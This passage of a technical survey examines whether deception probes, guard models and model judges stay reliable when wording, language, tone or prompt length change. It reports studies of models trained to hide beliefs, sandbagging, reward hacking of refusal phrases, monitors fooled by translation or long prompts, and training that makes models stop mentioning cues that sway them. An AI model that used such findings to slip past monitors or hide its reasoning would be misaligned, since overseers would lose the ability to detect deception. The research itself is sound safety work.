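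Wang and colleagues take the recovery as proof that the probes had learned the phrasing of instructions, but there is another possible explanation. Probes of this kind also classify most unfamiliar harmful requests as harmless, so they may do the same with anything that doesn't resemble their harmful training examples. The test with altered requests is stronger evidence because the probes raised false alarms there, which this tendency wouldn't explain.

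The language models had the necessary information. When asked directly, three of them correctly classified 96.5% to 100% of the requests in each of four collections. The training data were the more obvious problem. All the harmful examples came from one collection, so the link between harm and that collection's style never varied, and no invariance method could have separated the two.

Kramár and colleagues dealt with a change in prompt length between training and testing. Their probes detect when users ask Google's Gemini for help with cyberattacks, and most of the probes trained only on short prompts. The long test prompts contain a request among code and can reach about a million tokens. A linear probe averages its scores over all the tokens. If the 100 tokens of a request score $+5$ each and 900,000 tokens of code score $-1$ each, the average is about $-0.999$, almost the same as for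 the code alone.

One remedy is to average the scores within short windows of tokens and take the highest average. In the example, the request then gets a score of $+5$ however much code surrounds it. This raises the chance of false alarms. If each harmless window has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering the probe, independently of the others, a harmless text with 900,000 windows has a 59% chance of triggering it. In the table, "attention probe" means a probe that learns how much weight to give each token.

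| Probe | Harmful requests missed, short prompts (%) | Harmful requests missed, long prompts (%) | False alarms, long prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 13.6 |
| Attention | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Attention, highest ten-token window | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

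The last two rows compare building an invariance into the probe with using more varied training data. The two approaches perform about equally well, but training on long prompts cost 22 times as much. The engineers could build in the invariance because they knew which attribute was irrelevant and how it would change. Here, they knew that more surrounding code does not make a request safer.

### Lies of a different kind

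Changes in the type of lie seem to harm deception probes more than changes in language do. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained only on English lies detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an average score of 1.000. A perfect score may also mean that the lies were easy to recognize from some feature that survives translation, and the paper describes its control for length across model families as mixed.

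Changing the dataset gives much worse results. *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes*, an experiment published on an online forum, trained a probe on each of three datasets for five small models. Average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out examples from the training dataset, but 0.468 across the 30 tests on a different dataset. Eleven of the 30 scored below 0.5. Since the other 19 scored at least 0.5, those 11 must average 0.41 or less, so some probes had probably learned a feature whose relationship to deception reverses in another dataset.

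To find where transfer succeeds, Ying and colleagues wrote true and false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one type worked well on the others. It largely failed (AUROC about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, in which the model gives up its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. But a probe trained on all the types, including sycophantic lies, did about as well on each as the best specialized probe.

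Ying and colleagues conclude that poor transfer between datasets does not rule out a general truth direction, since training on one dataset may just fail to find it. They explain the poor transfer by proposing that truth directions differ in how general they are, and that a probe picks up a mixture of them. Like refitting the final layer with labelled test data, their joint result shows that suitable weights exist, but it does not show that the probe will detect a type of lie missing from training. They warn that even a broadly trained probe may miss new types.

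They also found a good predictor of transfer from one dataset to another, the similarity between the two datasets' probes:

$$\cos_{\Sigma}(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top}\Sigma\,w_B}},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test activations. This accounts for 98% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine, which gives equal weight to directions along which the activations hardly vary. But calculating it requires a probe trained on the new dataset, so it can explain a failure but not predict one before labels exist.

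### Consistency without labels

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues proposed in 2022, tries to find what a model knows without any labels. It turns each question into two texts, one ending in "yes" and one in "no". Exactly one of them should be true. If the probe gives them probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being true, CCS minimizes the average of

$$\big(p^+-(1-p^-)\big)^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2.$$

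The first term requires the probabilities to add up to 1. The second rules out the constant answer 0.5, which satisfies the first term but has a total loss of 0.25.

Like IRMv1's penalty, this consistency requirement has solutions other than the intended one. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that arbitrary features satisfy it. For example, a probe could output $p^+=1$ and $p^-=0$ when the question is about sport, and the reverse when it is not. Both terms would be zero for every question, although the probe only sorts questions by topic. In their experiments, unsupervised methods found whichever feature was most prominent in the activations, whether or not it was knowledge. They expect future unsupervised methods to have the same trouble, for instance in distinguishing what a model knows from what a character it is simulating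 knows.

*Still no lie detector for language models* criticizes supervised probes as well. It tested CCS and a method from Azaria and Mitchell (2023) that trains a probe on labelled statements. It found that both "fail to generalize in very basic ways" and argued that such methods are unlikely to work even if language models have beliefs. According to Ying and colleagues, one finding was that probes trained on affirmative sentences failed on negated ones. Bürger and colleagues (2024) replied that truth occupies two directions instead of one, which explains the failure with negation. This reply and the results of Ying and colleagues defend supervised probes more than CCS, because labels can distinguish truth from other consistent features, which consistency alone cannot do.

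### Erasing the presentation

Instead of training a probe to ignore an attribute, one can remove the attribute from the activations first. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), a method that Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, changes the activations as little as possible while ensuring that no linear classifier can predict the attribute better than a constant guess. For an attribute with two values, such as long and short, let $\delta$ be the difference between the two groups' mean activations, $\mu$ the overall mean and $\Sigma$ the covariance. Each vector $h$ becomes

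$$h'=h-\frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta.$$

Both groups then have the same mean. This is a linear version of overall independence from length, so it has the same weakness when length and quality are correlated.

Take the 100 answers in which length agrees with quality 80% of the time. Suppose one activation, $q$, is $+1$ for good answers and $-1$ for bad ones, and another, $\ell$, is $+1$ for long answers and $-1$ for short ones. Their correlation is 0.6, so the average long answer differs from the average short one in quality as well as length. LEACE sets the length activation to zero and changes the quality activation to $q-0.6\ell$:

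| | Long | Short |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Bad | −1.6 | −0.4 |

A threshold at zero still separates good answers from bad ones, but padding a good short answer now lowers its value from 1.6 to 0.4. Any probe that reads quality from these activations must penalize length, which was not necessary before the erasure. With noisy activations, the small gap between good long answers and bad short ones would also cause errors. If length and quality always agreed, the erasure would make the value zero for every answer, removing quality along with length.

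The obvious remedy is to estimate $\delta$ and $\Sigma$ from data in which length and quality are unrelated, such as a balanced sample or careful rewrites. In the example, this leaves $q$ unchanged. The remedy would not help if the model represented length and quality along the same direction, because any linear method that erased one would also erase the other.

Ying and colleagues found partial overlaps of this kind between types of truth. They used LEACE to erase one type at a time and then trained new probes for the remaining types. These probes still worked perfectly on their own data, but some failed on other types where they would otherwise have succeeded. Tests on familiar data would have missed these failures, so developers who erase an attribute of presentation would need to test the concept's probe on new datasets as well as on the old one.

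### More varied data or an invariance objective?

The success of joint training suggests that varied examples might be enough. Ying and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues in which truth probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% accuracy on new ones, while those trained on more than 40 transferred robustly. But in *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained a deception probe on more varied data and tested it on many models, and its median balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on lies and on honest answers) fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

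Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, reached a similar result with detectors more flexible than a linear probe. They fine-tuned Gemma-3 models to classify the models' own answers as lies or not, training on half of the lie types and testing on the rest. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the lie types used in training but reached only 0.70–0.75 on the others. Combining more datasets did not improve transfer. Detectors transferred between lies that looked alike, such as denying an ability and deliberately playing weak chess, but not from factual lies to role-play.

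Adding datasets probably helps only if the new data breaks the correlations between wording and lying that a detector relies on. If sycophantic lies all contain agreement and sandbagging lies all contain a denial of ability, a detector can learn each pattern as a separate rule, and learn a third rule for a third kind of lie. Those rules would fail on honest agreement and honest denials of ability written in the same style as the lies, but a wider variety of datasets does not necessarily include such examples.

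None of these studies trained a probe with IRM's penalty or a similar objective on the same data, so none compares the two approaches directly. The closest comparison is the Gemini one, in which a built-in invariance worked nearly as well as broader training data. But it involved one known attribute, and no one has a complete list of the attributes a deception probe should ignore.

### Lies told on instruction

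Researchers usually obtain deceptive examples by telling a model to deceive. The best known linear deception probe, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025, learns from factual statements that follow an instruction to be either honest or deceptive. The statements are the same in both cases, so the probe cannot rely on their wording, but it can learn to detect the instruction. The paper reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code set this threshold using the scores of individual tokens instead of each answer's average score. With the threshold corrected, the figure fell to 73.2%.

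Detectors can learn other shortcuts when the examples come from more than one model. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested detectors that use a numerical summary of a text to identify deliberate underperformance. The detectors caught 89% of cases when the data mixed several models, but 2% when the honest and deceptive texts came from the same model, because they had learned to recognize which model wrote the text.

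Even with one model, the labels may be wrong. Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false, and playing a role can change what a model believes. Hopkins and colleagues describe a model that plays a company's media representative and blames a drug recall on faulty packaging, although its instructions mention possible contamination. The model may be lying, or it may only be representing what such a character would say. To label their data, they recorded the model's answer to a neutral question, checked whether the model contradicted it under pressure, and had GPT-5 review the result. The review changed about a quarter of the labels. Some apparent failures to generalize could therefore be correct classifications of mislabelled examples.

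Ying and colleagues built a dataset in which the labels depend on how lying is defined. They told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that the user would expect false statements, and labeled true statements as lies. A probe trained on these labels had an AUROC of 0.28 on ordinary statements, well below chance. It had apparently learned to detect truth with the sign reversed, which matches how the training statements were labeled.

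Cooney and colleagues tried to get closer to unprompted lying by training 13 models to hide a belief. Some assume that the user is a woman, use feminine forms when translating into French, and deny knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers kept only training examples in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief, and tested some of the models on new tasks that depended on it. On these models, the Goldowsky-Dill probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.52, compared with 0.85 on instructed lies. AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe still ranked many answers correctly and part of the failure came from its threshold.

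To separate the effect of training from that of the subject matter, Cooney and colleagues gave untrained models written instructions to behave like the ones with a secret about gender. The Goldowsky-Dill probe was near chance here too, so its failure did not depend on how the models had acquired the behaviour. Another probe, which reads the activations when the model answers the follow-up question "did you lie?", scored 0.85 on the instructed models but had a median of 0.65 on the trained ones. Its success on instructed lies was therefore a poor guide to how well it would detect lies acquired in training. The trained models had learned from transcripts produced under instruction, and Cooney and colleagues caution that lying that arises in other ways may look different in the activations.

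## Monitors and safety training meant to ignore wording

A monitor that reads text should give the same verdict, such as "safe" or "unsafe", when only the wording changes, and a chat model should refuse a harmful request however it is phrased. In recent tests, rewording hardly affected the strongest monitors, but a change of language often affected smaller ones. An emotional tone affected models that judge answers, including new models. Training can make a model's behaviour more uniform, but someone has to decide which wording sets the standard for the others.

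### Separating wording from chance

The usual measure is the flip rate, the share of verdicts that change when someone alters the wording or context. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) points out that it counts the correction of a wrong verdict and the loss of a right one alike. Chance also causes flips, because many models can give different answers to the same text. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, therefore subtract the flips that occur when they simply send the text again:

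$$E=(\text{share changed by the rewrite})-(\text{share changed by a repetition}).$$

Correcting for noise can greatly reduce a monitor's measured sensitivity to wording. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) found that one monitor, gpt-oss-120b, changed 12.7% of its verdicts when they altered only the spacing of users' requests. Six kinds of English rewording each changed between 12.4% and 14.9% of its verdicts, so almost all of its apparent sensitivity to wording was noise.

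### Paraphrase and translation

Guard models are language models that label text or actions as safe or unsafe. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) had a small language model paraphrase chatbot answers and counted an answer as flipped if the guard labeled any paraphrase differently. Across six open guard models, fewer than 1% of the answers a guard had confidently rated safe flipped, compared with 36% to 75% of those it had confidently rated unsafe. Unusual styles such as legalese or pirate talk caused many false alarms, flipping 6% to 49% of the confidently safe answers.

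Some of these flips may be correct. LLaMA Guard's safety score fell from 0.50 to 0.02 when "They are required to return to their respective national jurisdictions" became "They should go back to their own country". The second sentence is a familiar taunt, and a guard meant to detect hostility should probably score it as less safe.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger avoided most of this difficulty by changing only the user's request. The guards they tested supervise AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. Before each action, the guard reads the request, the record so far and the proposed action, and decides whether to block it. Demirkiran and Ernstberger translated the requests for 1,220 such decisions into five languages. The table shows five of the 19 guards.

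| Guard | False alarms in English (%) | Change in German / Amharic (points) | Unsafe actions caught in English (%) | Change in German / Amharic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 97.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 33.8 | +4.7 / +5.0 | 97.7 | 0.0 / +1.7 |
| TS-Guard | 7.1 | +3.6 / +1.8 | 89.2 | −2.6 / +0.3 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 17.2 | −0.7 / −1.4 | 54.0 | −3.1 / −7.4 |
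| ShieldAgent | 43.8 | −7.6 / −3.8 | 91.8 | −0.9 / +1.7 |

English rewording mattered less. Averaged over the six rewordings, each general-purpose guard's flip rate was at most 1.4 points above its rate for spacing changes alone. Guards built for agents were the most sensitive to language, and ShieldAgent changed 12.1% of its verdicts in Swahili. But many of ShieldAgent's changes were corrections, since its false alarms became rarer in every language.

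*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes one possible cause of false alarms, a shortcut by which non-Latin script alone raises a guard's estimate of danger. This can't be the whole explanation for Nemotron 3.5, which had almost as many extra false alarms in German as in Amharic. Some guards may instead react to a mismatch between the language of the request and that of the agent's notes, which still restated the request in English in 60% of cases. An agent working for a German speaker might write its notes in German, so the test could overstate the effect for those guards.

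Effects on single requests can also be much larger than the averages. TS-Guard blocked 12% of the agent's actions when a request for a hotel in Paris was in English, and 92% when it was in Turkish. There were only 58 different requests, and Demirkiran and Ernstberger say their margins of error are probably too narrow.

Gemini's verdicts were perfectly stable because the record of the agent's actions was enough to decide these cases. When the researchers removed the request, its verdict stayed the same in all 3,660 comparisons. The test therefore cannot show whether Gemini would use the request when the same action is right for one user and wrong for another.

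### Order, tone and citations

A model judge reads two answers and picks the better one. The order of the answers should not affect the verdict, and it affects newer judges less. Lukassen and colleagues found that swapping the answers changed 37 and 21 more verdicts per 100 than expected by chance for two models from 2024, but at most 6 more for five models from 2026. On other data, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports flip rates of 32.0% for a very small judge and 11.7% to 14.7% for larger ones, without subtracting the flips expected by chance.

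The measured flip rate also depends on how researchers read the judge's verdict. Some save time by taking it from the probabilities of the judge's first word. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) examined 924 pairs on which the judges did not begin with a verdict. The shortcut gave a flip rate of 89.7%, compared with 47.5% when the judges wrote out their answers.

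Flips do at least identify doubtful verdicts. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), verdicts that depended on order agreed with the reference answer 47% to 51% of the time, which is about chance, while stable verdicts agreed 60% to 69% of the time.

Tone remains a problem. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing text. When the better answer had a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Tone affected the judges from 2026 to a similar degree. An invented citation in the better answer lowered a typical decision model's accuracy from 66% to 41%. Changing only the prompt's layout altered about 5% of these models' verdicts.

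The tone result needs careful interpretation because the two answers originally differed only in clarity and coherence, and the language model that wrote the emotional versions may have made them less clear. If it did, the new verdict could be correct. It may also be reasonable to distrust an invented citation.

### When all wordings count equally

Suppose a model handles one wording well and another badly. A penalty on the difference between the two outputs is symmetric if it pulls each towards the other, so it can improve the bad output or worsen the good one.

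Pinneri and Louizos ran into this when they trained guards to give every paraphrase the same score. If $p_i$ is the safety score of paraphrase $i$ and $\hat p$ a common target, the loss is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}|p_i-\hat p|.$$

Guards trained to match the average score across paraphrases drifted towards labelling everything safe and lost some accuracy. For example, if five paraphrases of a harmful answer score 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.95, their average is 0.52, just above the threshold for "safe".

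The alternative checks whether the scores are lopsided. If a few paraphrases score much higher than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile, here 0.25. If a few score much lower, it is the 75th percentile. Accuracy on a separate test then rose for five of the six guards and hardly changed for the sixth. But this target roughly follows the majority, so if a guard recognizes a harmful text in only a few of its wordings, training would teach it to miss those too.

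### Anchor Invariance Regularization

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, analyze the problem mathematically and propose a remedy, Anchor Invariance Regularization (AIR). They train a language model on several versions of each task. The anchors are versions, such as multiple-choice questions, whose answers software can check. The others are open-ended and mostly get their rewards from a model judge, which can be wrong.

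Let $R_a$ and $R_o$ be the risks on an anchor and an open-ended version, where risk means the expected reward with its sign reversed. For two versions, the variance penalty of REx gives

$$\tfrac12(R_a+R_o)+\tfrac{\lambda}{4}(R_a-R_o)^2,$$

and its gradient is

$$\tfrac12\big[1-\lambda(R_o-R_a)\big]\nabla R_a+\tfrac12\big[1+\lambda(R_o-R_a)\big]\nabla R_o.$$

If the anchor has the lower risk and $\lambda$ exceeds $1/(R_o-R_a)$, the first bracket is negative, so raising the anchor's risk lowers the loss. For example, if $R_a=0.1$ and $R_o=0.6$, the threshold is $\lambda=2$. With $\lambda=4$, if training cannot improve the open-ended answers, the loss is lowest when the anchor's risk has risen to 0.35.

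AIR changes the penalty so that only the open-ended version moves:

$$\tfrac12(R_a+R_o)+\lambda\big(R_o-\text{sg}[R_a]\big)^2.$$

The symbol sg, for stop-gradient, means that the training algorithm treats the anchor's current risk as a fixed number. The gradient of the penalty is then $2\lambda(R_o-R_a)\nabla R_o$, which has no $\nabla R_a$ term. The anchor's risk can still rise indirectly, because both versions share one network.

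The penalty also raises the open-ended version's risk when that risk is the lower of the two. Wang and colleagues intend this, because they treat an unusually high reward from the judge as a sign that the model has learned to please the judge. But if the open-ended answers really are better, the penalty makes them worse.

In practice the method samples three answers to each prompt and compares average rewards. It adds this term to the objective for each open-ended answer $y_i$ with reward $r_i$:

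$$\lambda\,(\bar r_a-\bar r_o)\,r_i\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x).$$

The rest of the objective comes from GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-14B on a mixture of harmful requests, moral dilemmas and mathematics. The table gives results on prompts that other models and procedures had generated. The first figure is accuracy on single prompts, and the second is the share of tasks on which the model got every version right.

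| Training | Safety (%) | Moral dilemmas (%) | Mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 73.0 / 13.7 | 62.7 / 14.7 | 82.3 / 40.7 |
| GRPO with the symmetric penalty | 62.3 / 8.8 | 53.1 / 3.7 | 83.2 / 42.5 |
| GRPO with AIR | 88.2 / 60.8 | 80.7 / 47.8 | 88.5 / 61.1 |

The symmetric penalty did harm where a judge supplied many of the rewards, but almost no harm in mathematics, where software can check most answers. This fits the theory. But the symmetric method with $\lambda=0$ is plain GRPO, so the middle row shows a penalty that was too strong, and a weaker one might have been harmless. AIR's gain was also less general than it looks in the table. With a related training algorithm, GSPO, AIR again helped greatly on safety and moral dilemmas, but the share of mathematics tasks where the model answered every version correctly fell from 54.9% to 51.3%.

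In another test, any answer to the open-ended versions earned full reward if it contained a phrase such as "I am sorry". The model trained with plain GRPO learned to produce the phrase without behaving safely. The model trained with AIR also earned the reward, but a stricter judge rated its behaviour much safer.

The safety prompts all came from a collection of harmful requests, so refusing more often would raise the score. The mathematics results rule out a model that refuses everything, but not one that refuses harmless questions containing alarming words, like those in XSTest.

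### Consistency training

A different approach uses the model's own response to a plain prompt as the standard. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) adds something irrelevant to the prompt, such as a user's opinion that 2 + 2 is 5 or a fictional scene around a harmful request, and trains the model to respond as it does to the plain version.

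The output-level form, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), comes from earlier work by Chua and colleagues. The initial model answers the plain prompt, and training then raises the probability of that answer $y$ after the wrapped prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCT}}=-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x_{\text{wrapped}}),\qquad y\sim\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x_{\text{plain}}).$$

Activation consistency training (ACT) instead matches the model's internal activations $h$ at each layer $l$ and token $t$:

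$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}}=\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\Big[\big\|h_{\theta,t,l}(x_{\text{wrapped}})-\text{sg}\big(h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x_{\text{plain}})\big)\big\|^2\Big].$$

It uses only the tokens that the two prompts share at the end, because matching all positions made training unstable. Both losses run only from the plain prompt to the wrapped one.

An earlier check suggested that matching activations could work. Copying the plain prompt's activations into Gemma 2 2B as it processed the wrapped prompt raised the rate at which the model avoided sycophancy from 49% to 86%.

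Both methods reduced sycophancy about equally in five models, and BCT did so without lowering accuracy on ordinary questions. The methods differed more on refusals. The table shows averages over two tests of each kind for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The harmless questions were chosen because they look harmful.

| Training | Harmful requests answered (%) | Harmless questions answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 38.1 | 88.3 |
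| BCT | 5.7 | 75.5 |
| Both | 6.6 | 75.7 |

On one of the harmful sets, BCT lowered the share of requests the model answered from 67.8% to 2.9%. It also made the model refuse noticeably more harmless questions, which ACT did not. All the refusal examples in training were harmful requests. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless ones would reduce the unnecessary refusals, but they did not test this.

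### Wording absent from training

Irpan and colleagues mixed familiar and unfamiliar wrappers in their refusal tests, so the results do not show how well the training transferred to unfamiliar ones. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained models to ignore one cue, someone else's argument for a wrong answer, and tested them on five others. BCT reduced the average influence of the new cues on Llama 3.1 8B but not on GPT OSS 20B. GPT OSS became more likely to stick to a wrong answer that the researchers had placed in its earlier reply. This was the only new cue that involved a multi-turn conversation.

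As another side effect of BCT, both models mentioned a cue much less often in answers that the cue still changed. BCT trains a model on answers to plain prompts, which contain no cue to mention, so the model learns not to mention cues. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning would then have less evidence that a cue had affected the answer.

Imran and colleagues therefore match only how often a behaviour occurs. Let $T_i$ be 1 if sampled answer $i$ follows the cue and 0 if it does not, $p$ the share that follow it, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the share that give the same wrong answer without the cue. The reward is

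$$r_i=-(p-p_{\text{ref}})(T_i-p).$$

With $p=0.40$ and $p_{\text{ref}}=0.05$, an answer that follows the cue gets a reward of −0.21, and one that does not gets +0.14. The rest of the text does not directly affect the reward. This method reduced the average influence of the new cues on both models and did not significantly reduce mentions of any of them. It needed only 64 training questions but sampled 256 answers for each.

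Training guards on ordinary paraphrases had uneven effects when Pinneri and Louizos tested them on the unfamiliar styles. All six guards flipped less often on answers they had confidently rated unsafe. But three flipped more often on answers they had confidently rated safe, with the rate rising from 18.9% to 26.9% in the larger Granite Guardian. The training made some guards more likely to raise a false alarm over an odd style.

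### When the reference answer is wrong

Consistency training assumes that the model answers the plain prompt well. Irpan and colleagues ensured this for refusals by keeping only the harmful requests that the model refused in plain form. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested what happens without that assurance by training models to misbehave in one of four ways, then applying consistency training. The table shows the average change in misbehaviour rate over 20 runs.

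| Fault trained in beforehand | BCT (points) | ACT (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Broad misbehaviour after training on narrow bad advice | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Relying on a spurious feature of restaurant reviews | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 | +18.8 |

ACT reduced sycophancy in only 2 of the 20 runs. BCT reduced it in 7, which could be chance. Africa and Mani attribute the difference from earlier results to their starting models, which were already sycophantic, so the reference answers often were too. In a broader comparison that included other consistency methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in Llama models without instruction training but hardly changed in the instruction-trained versions.

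The results for spurious features, the fault closest to those that invariant learning addresses, varied too much between runs to show a reliable effect in either direction.

Reward hacking fell sharply, so consistency training did not always spread the faults a model started with. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency suppresses behaviour that varies from answer to answer and strengthens behaviour that is stable. The sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of praise, while the reward hacks took many forms. But training models on their own answers without the consistency step also lowered reward hacking, by 7.1 points, so part of the improvement may come from any further training. Models also complied more with harmful requests after consistency training. Their average score on a test of such compliance rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with an increase in 489 of 494 runs.

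A developer who does not trust any one wording can use rate matching without a plain prompt by pulling every version's rate towards the average. Imran and colleagues describe this option but did not test it. This penalty is also symmetric, so it could make the model worse on a version it handles well.
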